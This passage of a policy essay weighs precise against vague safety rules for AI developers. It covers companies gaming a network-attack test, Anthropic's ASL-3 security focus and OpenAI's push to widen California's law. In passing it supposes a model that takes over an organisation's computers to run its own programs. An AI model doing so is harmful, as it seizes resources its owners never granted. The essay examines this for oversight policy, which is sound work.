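Karnofsky objects that people who find a rigid rule unreasonable will work to meet its letter rather than its spirit. A company under the revised clause could train its models to do badly on networks that resemble the tester's, then announce that the models had passed. The public might conclude that the models were safe, even though the test covers only one danger.

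A precise requirement can also draw effort away from more useful work. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard led it to focus on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security.

Definitions can also leave out the event that matters. After California's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to extend it, though the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, as Fortune (2026) noted. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company proposed covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". That definition might also exclude a model that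 took over an organisation's computers to run its own programs but could not reach any confidential data.

Vague rules also invite gaming, and they make it harder to see. OpenAI's critics had to argue about what a table in the Preparedness Framework meant. By contrast, if a company trained its models to fail the network test, an outsider could show this by running a different test and comparing the scores. A gap in a precise definition is also easier to find and close, and under the revised clause the company could close it the same day.

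This answers the complaint about gaming better than the one about false security. A developer can reduce false security by stating next to each score which dangers the test does not cover, and by keeping a general duty to stop for dangers that no clause describes. That duty would be as vague as the promises most developers make now, but the precise clause would still set a minimum, so a developer could not use a disagreement about the general duty to excuse a score of 8.
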